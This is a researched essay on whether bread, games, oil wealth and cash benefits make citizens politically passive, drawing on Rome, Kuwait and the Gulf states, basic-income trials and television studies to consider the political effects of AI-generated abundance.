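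If grain and games led the Romans to lose political power, both should have expanded before that loss, and the men who ended the Republic should have been especially generous with them. The history of the games partly fits this pattern. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen (reproduced on the website Elpenor) counted seven regular festivals in the late Republic, lasting 62 days in all. But several of them dated from the late third or early second century BC, so voters had enjoyed them for more than a hundred years without losing their assemblies.

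The history of Rome's grain distributions doesn't fit well with the idea that citizens gave up political power in exchange for grain. The number of recipients peaked while the assemblies were still passing laws, and Caesar more than halved it once he was dictator. Sulla's dictatorship is even harder to reconcile with the idea. He abolished the distributions and also took away the tribunes' freedom to propose laws. Some citizens got their grain back in 73 BC, and the tribunes recovered their freedom in 70 BC. If Sulla had been trading grain for political power, he should have offered more grain when he took power away.

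Under the Republic, grain was more like a reward for ruling. In Mommsen's words, the community "ruled and, because it ruled, had to be fed by its subjects". He disapproved, and thought politicians who courted voters with grain and games had undermined the old public spirit. He may have been right, but politicians courted these voters because their votes still mattered.

The gifts may have done more harm through their effect on the politicians who gave them than on the people who received them. Caesar borrowed heavily as a rising politician, partly to pay for shows, and needed to govern a profitable province to clear his debts. The governorship also gave him command of an army. Competition for voters' favour could therefore have helped to destroy the Republic without making the voters passive.

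Romans were familiar with the idea of trading rights for bread. Livy's history of Rome, *Ab urbe condita*, describes a food shortage in the early fifth century BC, when the senator Coriolanus proposed that the plebs should get grain at the old price only if the Senate got its old powers back. In the story, the plebs were so angry that they drove him into exile. Much of this is probably legend, but it suggests that later Romans considered such an offer outrageous.

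A Roman crowd came close to making that trade in 22 BC, when it demanded that Augustus become dictator and take over the grain supply. But the crowd was hungry, which suggests that fear of famine can make people hand power to a ruler, whereas La Boétie's argument was about people made docile by pleasure. The crowd was also appealing to a man who already controlled the army, having defeated his last rival nine years earlier.

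### Did provision come after the loss?

Grain distributions began almost a century before Augustus came to power, and the ration stayed the same for about two centuries after his reign. The emperors therefore did not introduce free grain, or increase it, to make up for taking away elections.

According to *Emperors and the Games*, Augustus outdid everyone before him in the number, variety and splendour of his shows. He gave games four times in his own name and 23 times for other magistrates who were away or short of money. But the games began to grow grander while the assemblies were still electing magistrates, so the timing only loosely matches the people's loss of political power.

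Juvenal's order makes more sense as a description of what people could hope for. Citizens of the Republic wanted cheap grain too, and could also help elect the consul they wanted. Their descendants may have cared no more about bread than they did, but without elections, bread and games were among the few things they could still hope to get from their rulers.

### Did provision make the loss easier to sustain?

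Tiberius moved elections from the popular assembly to the Senate in AD 14, soon after Augustus died. Tacitus reports in *The Annals* that the people responded only with "idle murmurs". The senators were happy because they no longer had to buy votes or beg for them. Augustus had just left the state and people 43.5 million sesterces in his will, and the treasury was about to pay for new games in his honour. The money and games may have kept everyone quiet, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

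Tacitus's account offers explanations other than bread and circuses. The emperor already chose the most important magistrates, so voters were losing their say in only a few minor contests. Hardly anyone alive had seen the Republic at work. Soldiers had stood guard at Augustus's funeral, which reminded people that the army would defeat any uprising.

By contrast, three legions in Pannonia, a frontier region south of the Danube, mutinied that year for higher pay and for discharge after sixteen years. Tiberius sent his son to deal with them, who promised to put their case to his father and then had the ringleaders killed. Nobody had to negotiate with the voters in Rome. But the soldiers were both armed and poorly paid, so the comparison doesn't show whether comfort or weakness kept the city quiet. The same uncertainty arises in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

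Romans had a better opportunity to regain political power in AD 41, when senators discussed restoring the Republic after the emperor Gaius was murdered. Josephus writes that ordinary people were glad when the Praetorian Guard chose Claudius instead, because they saw emperors as a check on the senators' greed and a protection against civil war. He also says that Gaius's shows and gifts of meat had won over some women and young people. Such benefits were thus one of several reasons for supporting an emperor, and apparently not the main one. The guard would probably have made Claudius emperor whatever the people thought.

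If free grain had been suppressing a demand for elections, people should have made that demand during shortages. Yet the hungry crowds in the surviving accounts asked Tiberius and Claudius for food, and asked Commodus to execute Cleander. Elite writers may have ignored other demands, but this evidence suggests that a reliable grain supply prevented food riots and did little to hold back a movement for political rights. It also helped emperors stay popular. Fronto thought so, and Augustus kept the dole even though he disliked it.

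### Did the Romans give up their votes for peace?

Devereaux argues that the Romans accepted Augustus because they were exhausted by killing. Civil wars had continued on and off from 91 to 31 BC. He estimates that Italy supplied an average of about 170,000 soldiers a year in that period, though he calls his method sloppy and thinks the true number was a little lower. That was close to the level in the worst years of the war against Hannibal, but now Romans were mostly killing one another. In 82 and 43 BC the winners also had many of their political enemies killed. By the time Augustus stopped the fighting, almost nobody could remember the Republic working well.

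This explains much more than the grain does, and other historians have given peace a similar importance. *The Roman Revolution* describes the question facing the Romans as "Liberty or stable government". But Devereaux concludes that they "sold their votes" for peace, which suggests a choice they hardly had. Augustus commanded the only large army left, and Tacitus writes that war and judicial murder had already removed anyone with the spirit to oppose him. Devereaux's own reading of Juvenal, in which violent men broke the Romans, fits this better than the claim that they sold their votes.

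The appeal of peace is also hard to separate from the appeal of bread. Tacitus says that Augustus won over civilians with cheap food and everybody with peace. Sextus Pompey's fleet stopped the grain ships during the civil wars, so people in Rome who wanted the fighting to end presumably wanted it partly so that they could eat.

Residents of Rome could vote most easily, but Yakobson notes that they were practically exempt from military service in the late Republic. Devereaux's 170,000 soldiers therefore came largely from elsewhere in Italy. Their number is a poor measure of how tired the city's residents were, although those residents did suffer from the purges and shortages.

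Exhaustion also explains the acceptance of Augustus better than it explains the quiet of AD 14, which came 44 years after Actium. By then, many citizens had lived their whole lives under one ruler. According to Tacitus, as Augustus lay dying, more people feared civil war than spoke up for freedom, but some wanted war. La Boétie's argument about custom fits this generation well, because people who had never cast a meaningful vote had little reason to miss it.

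### What changes with real abundance

The late Republic's urban voters had something in common with people in an automated economy. They paid no direct taxes and rarely served in the army, and provincial farmers grew much of their food. Yet they kept real political power for more than a century after 167 BC, because rival politicians needed their votes. This gives some support to Barnett and colleagues, who expect democracy to spread the wealth from AI.

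But the voters could not defend their power against soldiers. Many soldiers came from the countryside, too far from Rome to vote easily. Yakobson suggests this is partly why the Republic never dealt properly with their need for land, and they followed generals who promised it. An automated army would not need land, but it could also overrule voters if its commander ignored an election.

Rome provides much less evidence about the political effects of comfort, since recipients of the dole still had to work. Real abundance would also end the food shortages that brought many angry crowds together. People might then confront their rulers less often, or they might have more time to care about how they were governed. Rome never had that kind of abundance, so its history doesn't show which would happen.

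The emperors also needed to keep poor people in work. Suetonius reports that an engineer offered Vespasian, emperor from AD 69 to 79, an inexpensive way to move heavy columns to the Capitol. Vespasian rewarded him well but refused to use the invention, saying, "You must let me feed my poor commons." He fed many of them by paying them wages. A ruler whose machines also grew the food could have used the invention and still fed them.

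## States that live on oil and provide for their citizens

Unlike Vespasian, some governments today can keep their citizens comfortable without finding useful work for them. They get most of their revenue from oil, an industry that employs few people. They are the closest modern example of what people fear from AI, but they vary widely. Some leave most of their people poor, and until 2024 Kuwait, one of the richest, had an elected parliament that could force ministers out.

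### The theory of the rentier state

A "rentier state" is a state that receives large rents from foreigners. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term this meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. In the early twentieth century, it had meant a European country that lent money to foreign governments. A rent is income far above the cost of production, such as the gap between the few dollars it takes to pump a barrel of Gulf oil and the price a refinery pays for it. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi added that the rent must go directly to the state, and that only a few people generate it while the rest distribute or spend it. His co-editor, Giacomo Luciani, argued that a government with such an income has little need to tax its people, who are then less likely to demand a say in government.

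An economy run by AI would fit Beblawi's condition that few people earn the money. It might not fit the others, since an AI company could sell mostly to customers at home and keep the profits.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) tests three explanations drawn from earlier case studies. One is that governments use oil money to relieve pressure for change by taxing lightly, spending heavily on jobs and favours, and keeping independent groups from forming. Jill Crystal, for example, found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants.

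Another explanation is that oil money pays for repression. Citizens of oil states may want democracy as much as anyone, but their governments can afford more soldiers and police. Iran spent much of its oil wealth on its armed forces before 1979, though a revolution still overthrew the shah that year.

Oil may also make a country rich without the social changes that usually come with wealth. When a country grows rich through industry, people move into skilled jobs that give them bargaining power and practice in thinking for themselves. An oil boom can raise incomes without creating many such jobs. This explanation, like the one about low taxes, is about lost leverage, and comfort keeps people quiet only in the argument about spending.

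### What Ross found

Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each government from 0 for complete autocracy to 10 for full democracy, and measured fuel exports as a share of the economy. He estimated how well those exports predicted the score five years later, controlling for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, membership in the OECD group of mostly rich countries, and the year.

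Each extra percentage point of fuel exports as a share of the economy was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower. For a state as dependent on oil as Kuwait, where fuel exports equalled 46 percent of the economy, Ross estimated a loss of 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poor countries. A $10 billion oil field in a country of 20 million people would lower its score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800 a year, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Food and other farm exports had no such effect, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and earns the state little.

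The estimate is less convincing for the Gulf. When Ross allowed for other things the states of the Arabian Peninsula have in common, the effect of oil fell by about 60 percent. Being on the peninsula then lowered a country's score by 3.7 points, while oil on Kuwait's scale lowered it by only about 0.6. But nearly every state there has oil, so the method can't clearly separate the effect of oil from the effect of being on the peninsula.

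Ross's tests of the explanations were weaker still. The estimated effect of oil fell by 17 percent when he allowed for taxes, by 7 percent when he allowed for government spending and by 6 percent when he allowed for military spending. Most of the effect therefore came from something he had not measured or had measured badly. His figure for government spending covers purchases and salaries, including those for defence, but leaves out cash payments to citizens, so it is little help in judging whether benefits make people accept autocracy.

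### Does oil really keep autocrats in power?

A footnote in Ross's article reports that oil lost its statistical significance when he compared each country only with its own past. Comparing different countries can mislead because Saudi Arabia, for example, differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their challenge on comparing countries with their own past, using data going back as far as 1800. Of the 53 countries they studied that relied on oil or minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

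Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that comparing a country only with its own past is not enough. Oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries did so faster, so oil may still have slowed democratization.

They also argued that most of those two centuries were irrelevant. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the late 1960s a few Western companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. By one estimate, the governments' share of profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

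Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often as the oil producers. The gap grew to five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as oil producers. The difference remained when they used Haber and Menaldo's own data and compared each country with its past.

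The size of the effect is uncertain. In one version of the analysis, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if oil's effect began to change in 1980, but by 4.7 points if the change began in 1984. Andersen and Ross also admit that they can't prove nationalisation was the cause. If they are right, oil helped autocrats only once governments controlled the income. AI profits that stayed with private companies might therefore have different effects, although the companies could become powerful themselves.

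Later evidence mostly supports a limited version of the claim. Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2020) found that major oil discoveries help autocrats stay in power. Countries also seem to become more democratic when their oil output falls. Of 36 oil-producing countries whose output fell for at least ten years, 33 were more democratic ten years after peak output than at the peak, and they had democratized faster than other countries.

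But oil does not have the same effect everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll conclude that Guyana's huge recent discoveries have not fundamentally changed its politics. Some critics think the whole pattern comes from historical events in the Middle East and North Africa that had little to do with oil.

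There is fairly good evidence that oil income has helped existing autocracies survive since about 1980. There is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies, and Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. None of these studies shows that autocracies survive because their citizens are comfortable.

### Neglect in Equatorial Guinea, provision in the Gulf

Writers on AI use oil states to support opposite predictions. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, uses them to argue that governments will stop investing in people whose work they no longer need. Barnett and colleagues point to Qatar's comfortable citizens as a sign of how well everyone could live.

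Equatorial Guinea, a small country in Central Africa, fits the first prediction. Teodoro Obiang took power in a coup in 1979, and large offshore oil fields began producing in the 1990s. Average income soon became one of the highest in Africa, but many people still lacked clean water. In 2017 a French court convicted Obiang's son, the vice-president, of laundering stolen public money, some of which had paid for a mansion in Paris and a collection of sports cars.

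Obiang in Equatorial Guinea and the Gulf's rulers all had oil money and little need for taxes, so something else must explain why only the Gulf's rulers shared so much of the money with their citizens. Qatar and Kuwait have far more oil and gas per citizen, so they can more easily afford to be generous. Gulf rulers also had older obligations to merchants and tribes, and their citizens could compare them with the rulers of rich neighbouring states. This suggests that if AI makes a government rich, its existing obligations to its people may affect how much it shares as much as its wealth does.

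Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait don't tax their citizens' wages, and they provide free health care and schooling, help with housing and many government jobs. *Kuwait*, an essay by Bryn Barnard for the Institute of Current World Affairs, describes a state that guarantees citizens a job, often with little to do, and almost never fires them. An investigation found one employee who had collected a salary for more than ten years without turning up. Barnard taught art in Kuwait for five years, and his account is personal and often unflattering, but he also mentions a successful television industry and artists whose careers grew out of state support.

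These benefits are hard to value. In an interview for Fair Observer's *FO Talks*, Barnard puts them at $33,000 to $60,000 a year. His essay gives nearly the same range for Kuwait's economic output per person, so he may have confused the two.

Foreigners do most of the work. Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens among 4.5 million residents, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). NEPF's *Artificial Labour Markets in the Gulf* estimates that citizens make up about 12 percent of Qatar's population. Many migrants work under *kafala*, a system that ties their right to stay to an employer.

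These migrants could stop the economy if they all refused to work, yet they have less political power than citizens because employers can replace them and governments can deport them. After the Gulf War of 1991, Kuwait drove out most of its Palestinians, who had numbered about 400,000 and done much to build the modern country. Doing essential work gives people little leverage if a government can remove them before they organise.

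Qatar seems to be the clearest case of comfortable people giving up political rights. In 2021, it held its first elections for most of the seats on its advisory council. By the official count, about 90 percent of voters in a 2024 referendum agreed to let the emir appoint all the members again. But the council had limited powers, and the elections had caused protests because the rules barred many members of a large tribe from voting. Nobody could safely campaign against the emir either. Qataris did not resist the change, but the vote is weak evidence of how many were happy with it.

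### The payments of 2011

When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Gulf rulers spent heavily. Saudi Arabia announced packages worth about $130 billion, including 500,000 homes, bonuses for state employees and 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry. Qatar raised civil servants' pay by 60 percent. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, and free basic food for more than a year, officially to celebrate national anniversaries.

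Saudi Arabia and Qatar stayed mostly quiet. But the Saudi government also banned demonstrations and filled the streets with police on the day activists had chosen for a protest. The 60,000 jobs were partly a way to strengthen the security forces. It is therefore unclear whether money or fear did more to prevent unrest.

In February 2011, the king of Bahrain promised each family 1,000 Bahraini dinars, about $2,650. Mass protests began three days later. Many of the protesters belonged to the country's Shia majority, which had long complained of discrimination by its Sunni rulers, and a single payment did not address that complaint. The government crushed the uprising in March, after Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to help.

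Kuwaitis were still receiving free food that November when protesters broke into the parliament building over claims that politicians had taken bribes. The prime minister resigned within two weeks.

### Kuwait's assembly

Kuwait's citizens won a say in government partly because their rulers once needed them. Before oil, the ruling family depended on money from merchants, who in 1938 forced the emir to accept an elected council. He dissolved it within months, but the 1962 constitution created a National Assembly with 50 elected members. The emir chose the prime minister, but the assembly could reject laws, question ministers in public and vote them out of office.

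Kuwait's emirs suspended the assembly from 1976 to 1981 and again in 1986. When Iraq invaded in 1990, the ruling family fled. It needed Kuwaitis to support its return rather than make terms with the occupiers or look for other leaders. At a meeting in Saudi Arabia that October, it promised the opposition that it would restore constitutional government. The United States, whose army led the liberation, also pressed for elections, and Kuwait held them in 1992.

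For the next three decades, Kuwaitis had both generous benefits and an assertive parliament. In 2006 it voted to remove a new emir who was too ill to rule. Its members also demanded more for citizens, such as relief from private debts, and blocked a law that would have let the government borrow. Disputes between parliament and the cabinet became so frequent that Kuwait held four elections between December 2020 and April 2024.

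Kuwait's emir, Sheikh Mishal, dissolved the newly elected assembly on 10 May 2024, before it had met. He suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years and took over the assembly's powers together with his cabinet. In 2025 the government passed a borrowing law by decree. In June 2026 a committee of the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to a law that suspends the assembly's internal rules, according to the newspaper Al-Jarida (2026).

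The authorities also prosecuted former members. Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) describes final rulings from September 2026 that sentenced several to prison, mostly for things they had said or posted online. Musallam al-Barrak, the best-known opposition politician, received three years but was abroad. Some cases concerned criticism of a rule requiring everyone to give fingerprints and face scans. The court also convicted 15 people whom a lower court had acquitted, giving them no prison time but demanding bail of 1,000 dinars, the amount the state had given every citizen in 2011.

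Meanwhile, the government had been taking away people's citizenship, and had done so to more than 50,000 people in recent years, according to Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026). That is roughly one person for every 30 current citizens. The government says it is correcting forgery and fraud. One of the 415 people in that October's decrees was reportedly a billionaire, and most had become citizens through a relative, usually a parent.

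Barnard thinks the campaign is also a way to cut the cost of benefits. This is plausible, although removing 3 percent of the recipients would not save much, and the government has not given saving money as a reason. A state that pays only its citizens can reduce its obligations by changing who counts as a citizen. Recipients of the Roman grain dole faced a similar risk when Caesar cut the list.

In August 2026 a new law barred naturalised Kuwaitis from voting or standing for office (Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026)). Nobody can currently vote for the assembly, so the law will take effect in practice only if elections resume. Kuwait was still revoking people's citizenship in December, when Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported 33 new cases.

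### What Kuwaitis could withhold

Kuwaitis had no income tax to withhold, and a strike by office workers with little to do would hardly have hurt the government. A strike by citizens in the oil industry could hurt it more. When thousands of them went on strike in April 2016 over planned pay changes, output fell from nearly 3 million barrels a day to 1.1 million. But they went back to work after three days without winning the concessions they wanted, and there was no similar strike to defend the assembly in 2024.

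Citizens also had a lot to lose. Suppose a family's state salary and benefits are worth $30,000 a year, and joining a protest brings a 2 percent risk of losing them for 20 years. The expected cost is 0.02 × $600,000 = $12,000, before counting the risk of prison. Fear of such a loss would be reasonable, since in 2014 the government withdrew the citizenship of a media owner, a former member of parliament, and al-Barrak's spokesman.

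Some Kuwaitis probably welcomed the suspension. They had watched years of deadlock while Dubai and Doha built airports and metro lines, and many blamed the assembly. People may also have expected the assembly to return, as it had after two earlier suspensions. With critics in prison or abroad, it is impossible to tell how much of the quiet came from weariness, hope or fear.

Kuwait's citizens received similar benefits when their assembly was powerful and after they lost it. The benefits therefore neither prevented them from taking part in politics nor protected their right to do so.

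### How oil differs from full automation

Oil income can fall suddenly, and a government short of money may need its people again. In Jordan, a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad led to stronger demands for representation in the 1980s. But scarcity does not always help citizens. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and Kuwait's emir suspended the assembly that year. Saudi Arabia introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020 without giving citizens a vote. John Waterbury, whom Ross cites, had already observed that taxes in the Middle East provoked revolts but not demands for democracy. Income from AI might be steadier than income from oil, which would leave citizens with even fewer chances to press for representation.

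The Gulf's foreign workers can strike, go home or complain to their own governments, and employers must pay enough to attract them. Replacing them with machines would remove even these limits. A study of Qatar's labour market estimates that adopting AI could eliminate 670,064 jobs held by foreigners and 49,764 held by Qataris, though it considers automation on that scale unlikely. Foreigners hold 93 percent of those jobs, which is about their share of the workforce. NEPF expects small states like Qatar to be especially keen to replace migrants, to reduce their dependence on foreigners. Replacing migrants would take little leverage from citizens who already do little of the work.

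The Gulf's rulers also still rely on human soldiers and police. Bahrain has long filled many of these jobs with foreigners, who are less likely to side with a local crowd but can still refuse orders or leave.

The Gulf monarchies also rely on outside powers for protection. American troops helped restore Kuwait's rulers in 1991 and are still based there, and Saudi forces helped save Bahrain's king in 2011. Foreign protectors can strengthen an assembly or help crush a protest, depending on what they want. With their protection, Gulf rulers also need fewer of their own citizens as soldiers. A government with a reliable automated army might not need citizens or allies to defend it.

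## Whether benefits and entertainment make people politically passive

Studies of individuals can show more clearly than Kuwait's history whether comfort makes people politically passive, because they compare people who received money with similar people who did not. Nearly all these studies are from democracies, and they mostly contradict the idea that people on benefits stop caring about politics.

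The studies measure different possible effects of receiving money. Recipients might vote less and pay less attention to politics, vote as often as before but reward whoever pays them, or organise to protect the payments. The first two would suit a ruler who wanted little opposition, but recipients who organised could cause more trouble than they did when they had nothing to protect.

### Do people vote less when they get free money?

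OpenResearch, a non-profit research group, organised the largest American trial. It randomly assigned 1,000 low-income adults to receive $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* finds no effect on voting or other political activity. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, and the trial was precise enough to rule out an increase in voting as large as that gap would predict. It would presumably have detected a fall of the same size too.

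Some recipients did withdraw from politics. One told interviewers that "my personal peace is more important" than anything going on outside. But people in the $50 group who avoided politics gave much the same reasons, such as anger, division and a lack of energy, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Without this comparison group, an observer could easily have blamed the money for the recipients' withdrawal.

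A longer-running case comes from North Carolina, where the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino in the 1990s and began sharing the profits among all its adult members. The payments have averaged roughly $4,700 a year. *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) studied families in a survey that had begun following local children before the casino opened. The money had no effect on whether parents voted. Children from the poorer families, however, became more likely to vote as adults, which narrowed the gap with children from better-off homes. The researchers think income matters most while children are developing the abilities and habits that later make voting easy.

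Araújo found that an unconditional cash payment to poor residents in Brazil raised voter turnout by three percentage points. The study compared places, so other changes in the same towns could explain part of the rise. Alaska's yearly dividend also seems to have raised turnout.

The main contrary result comes from a different Alaskan programme, which paid older people who had lived in the state for at least 25 years. *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?* (Loeffler, 2022) describes a study by Paasha Mahdavi of people who applied for it around the time of the 1976 election. Those who got onto the programme before the election were less likely to vote. Mahdavi's explanation is that they put their own spending ahead of politics. This fits the worry that comfort makes people politically passive, but the sample was fairly small. It also covered only new recipients at a single election,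 and the novelty of a first cheque could wear off long before the next election.

### Payments with and without supervision

In Finland, removing work-related conditions from unemployment payments seems to have increased voter turnout among recipients, even though the amount stayed about the same. From January 2017 to December 2018, the government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, whether or not they looked for work. Another 173,222 unemployed people got about as much in ordinary benefits, but had to follow an employment plan or risk losing the money.

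In *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen matched people who received the basic income and a comparison group to official voting records. Turnout in the April 2017 municipal elections was 36 percent in the comparison group and about three points higher among recipients. The increase was six to eight points among people who vote only sometimes, and some of the effect lasted into national elections after the payments had stopped. The 2017 records covered only 655 recipients, so a three-point increase amounts to about 20 extra voters.

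More money can't easily explain the increase in turnout. Turnout rose among recipients who stayed unemployed, whose income had barely changed, but not among those who found a job and kept the €560 on top of their wages. The researchers advise caution about this comparison because the payment may have influenced who found work. But surveys also found that recipients trusted politicians more and had a stronger sense that they could influence events. Perhaps they felt more like citizens because they no longer had to satisfy an official.

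Supervision may have the opposite effect. Hirvonen and colleagues discuss Joe Soss's work on Aid to Families with Dependent Children, a former American benefit for poor families. Recipients were proud of having learned to deal with a difficult bureaucracy and were, if anything, more confident than other citizens in their political abilities. But they doubted that the government would listen to them, and they voted less. Other researchers, such as Lawrence Mead, have argued that requiring people to look for work should draw them into public life. The Finnish trial is better evidence on this than studies of existing claimants, who may differ from other people in ways that also affect voting.

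If everyone received an AI income by right, the Finnish result gives some reason to expect people to stay politically involved. If officials could question recipients every month and stop their payments, people might learn to avoid drawing attention to themselves, even if the payments were generous.

### Gratitude to the government

Uruguay provides the clearest evidence that money can win support for a government. A left-wing coalition took office there in March 2005 and started a temporary programme for poor households. It paid about $70 a month, more than half of the earnings applicants had reported, and most families also got a card for buying food. Nearly a tenth of households took part.

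The government used a formula to predict each household's income and decide who qualified. Applicants did not know the formula or the cut-off, so households just below the line were almost identical to those just above it. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2009) compared 1,942 households close to the line. In 2007, recipients were 11 to 14 percentage points more likely than non-recipients to prefer the government to the previous one. A few months after the programme ended, the difference was still 8 to 12 points.

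Recipients supported the government but also reported more interest in politics than the households that had narrowly missed out. Turnout is a poor measure of engagement here because voting is compulsory in Uruguay. But recipients saw their country more favourably. They were less likely to think that social differences had grown over the past year, although both groups lived in the same society. Of the study's findings, this comes closest to supporting the fear that comfortable people will overlook what is happening around them.

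Manacorda and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require gratitude. Poor voters can't be sure which politicians will help them, so they treat a payment as information. In the main version of their model, both groups start out expecting about $45 a month from the new government, and give this guess half as much weight as what then happens. A household that receives $70 comes to expect

(0.5 × 45 + 70) ÷ 1.5 ≈ $62 a month,

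while a household that receives nothing comes to expect about $15. With the payments over, the model predicts that 74.4 percent of former recipients will support the government, and 74.6 percent did. Gratitude that faded slowly would fit these figures as well. The difference could matter a great deal later, since a voter who supports a government because it is likely to pay should turn against it when it looks likely to stop.

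The effect on a national election would have been modest. If all recipients had responded like those near the line, a 14-point gain among a tenth of households would have added about 1.4 points nationally. The study did not cover the taxpayers who paid for the programme, and the government may have lost support among them.

Gratitude also seems to wear off. In *Do Government Benefits Affect Officeholders' Electoral Fortunes?*, Rendleman and Yoder studied American states that introduced a tax credit for low-paid workers. Governors who introduced it gained votes and approval, but only in the first years. Baumgartner reports in *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* that larger benefits in Brazil brought more people to the polls but earned politicians little lasting support, while cutting benefits appears to have lost them votes. If that pattern holds generally, a government that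 pays people for decades will get less and less gratitude, but voters will still punish it for stopping, as long as there are elections.

Recipients in the OpenResearch trial came to like their state's governor slightly more, although the cash came from non-profits. They also felt about two points warmer, on a scale of 100, towards their own and other racial groups. OpenResearch suggests that people in a better mood think better of those in charge. A general improvement in living standards might therefore help any ruler a little, whoever was responsible for it. But the cash did not change whether recipients voted, which party they preferred or how strongly they supported democracy.

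### Pensioners and the defence of Social Security

American pensioners receive far more support than anyone in these trials, and they receive it for life. They are also among the country's most active citizens. Older people were once the least active age group, according to Campbell's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*. Social Security, the public pension that Congress created in 1935, at first paid small sums to a minority of retired people. By the 1970s it covered nearly all of them and kept most out of poverty. By the early 1980s older people had overtaken younger people in voting, giving money to campaigns and contacting officials.

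Campbell thinks the pension gave older people the means to take part in politics and a reason to do so. It also gave them a common identity, which made it easier for parties and lobby groups to organise them. When the Reagan administration tried to cut benefits for early retirees in 1981, older people flooded Congress with letters, and the proposal's supporters soon dropped it. They later fought George W. Bush's attempt to privatise part of the pension system.

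Which pensioners are politically active is more informative than how active pensioners are overall. Richer people are normally more active in every kind of politics, but Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to contact an official to complain about their Social Security payments. Poorer pensioners would also lose a larger share of their income if Congress cut those payments. In 1992, Social Security provided 82 percent of income for pensioners in the poorest fifth and 18 percent for those in the richest fifth, so a 10 percent cut would reduce the incomes of the poorest fifth by about 8 percent and those of the richest fifth by less than 2 percent.

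The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a 1990 survey with only 235 older respondents, and even the poorest had an estimated chance of at most about 6 percent of having complained to an official in the past five years. People on middle incomes were the most likely to vote or give money with Social Security in mind. The history also cannot show that the pension made older people politically active, because their health and education were changing too. Still, the people who depended most on the state were not the least active on this issue.

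Retirement gives people time as well as money. In the same survey, pensioners reported more than 12 hours a day free of work, housework, study and sleep, compared with five for people aged 35 to 49. They used some of that time in churches and clubs, where they practised skills such as writing letters and running meetings. Political parties also contacted poor pensioners as often as rich ones, which was not the case among younger people.

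Dependence did not always have this effect on the American welfare recipients whom Soss studied. Pensioners paid into Social Security while they worked, so they feel little shame about claiming it and see it as theirs. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted contributions to give them a "legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions. People born after full automation could not earn a pension this way, but they might still regard an AI income as their right if a law gave them a share of the machines' output.

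### What television and the internet do

Benefits can remove a reason for anger, whereas entertainment can take time and attention that people might otherwise give to politics. People mostly watch television at home, so they lack the chance Roman spectators had to gather in a crowd and shout at the emperor.

Television reduced voting in the United States. It reached different parts of the country in different years, mostly in the 1940s and 1950s, and the economist Matthew Gentzkow used these differences to estimate its effect on voting in *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006). Turnout fell where television arrived, by enough to account for between a quarter and a half of the national decline since the 1950s. People also read fewer newspapers and knew less about politics. The fall in turnout was largest in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered and television largely ignored.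 Viewers seem to have voted less because they had swapped newspapers for a medium with much less political news, rather than because they had become too contented to vote.

In Italy, entertainment television helped Silvio Berlusconi win votes. His commercial channels spread across the country in the early 1980s, showing films, soap operas and game shows but no news. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), compared towns that could receive the channels before 1985 with similar towns that got them later. Reception depended partly on whether hills blocked the signal, which was unrelated to a town's politics. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party's share of the vote was about one percentage point higher in the towns that had received his channels early, and some advantage remained through five elections.

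The effect was strongest among people who had been very young or fairly old when the channels arrived, the groups that watched most. Those who grew up with the channels did worse on reading and arithmetic tests as adults and were less involved in civic life. This is better evidence for the fear about entertainment than anything in the studies of cash. But one point is a small effect for a whole town, and Berlusconi's voters were still taking part in elections. Light entertainment seems to have made some of them easier to persuade.

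In East Germany, a dictatorship, most people could watch West German television, but the signal did not reach the area around Dresden. Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller, in *Opium for the Masses* (2009), used this geographic difference and formerly secret surveys of young people from 1988 and 1989. Those with access to Western television, who watched it mainly for entertainment, were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its government. People in the Dresden area were also more likely to apply to leave the country, which makes it less likely that viewers were just giving safe answers in the surveys.

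Yet the government fell within about a year of these surveys. In a later study of the 1989 protests, Kern found no evidence that Western television had slowed or sped up their spread. Television may have made an unpleasant system easier to bear without making people unwilling to join protests that had already begun.

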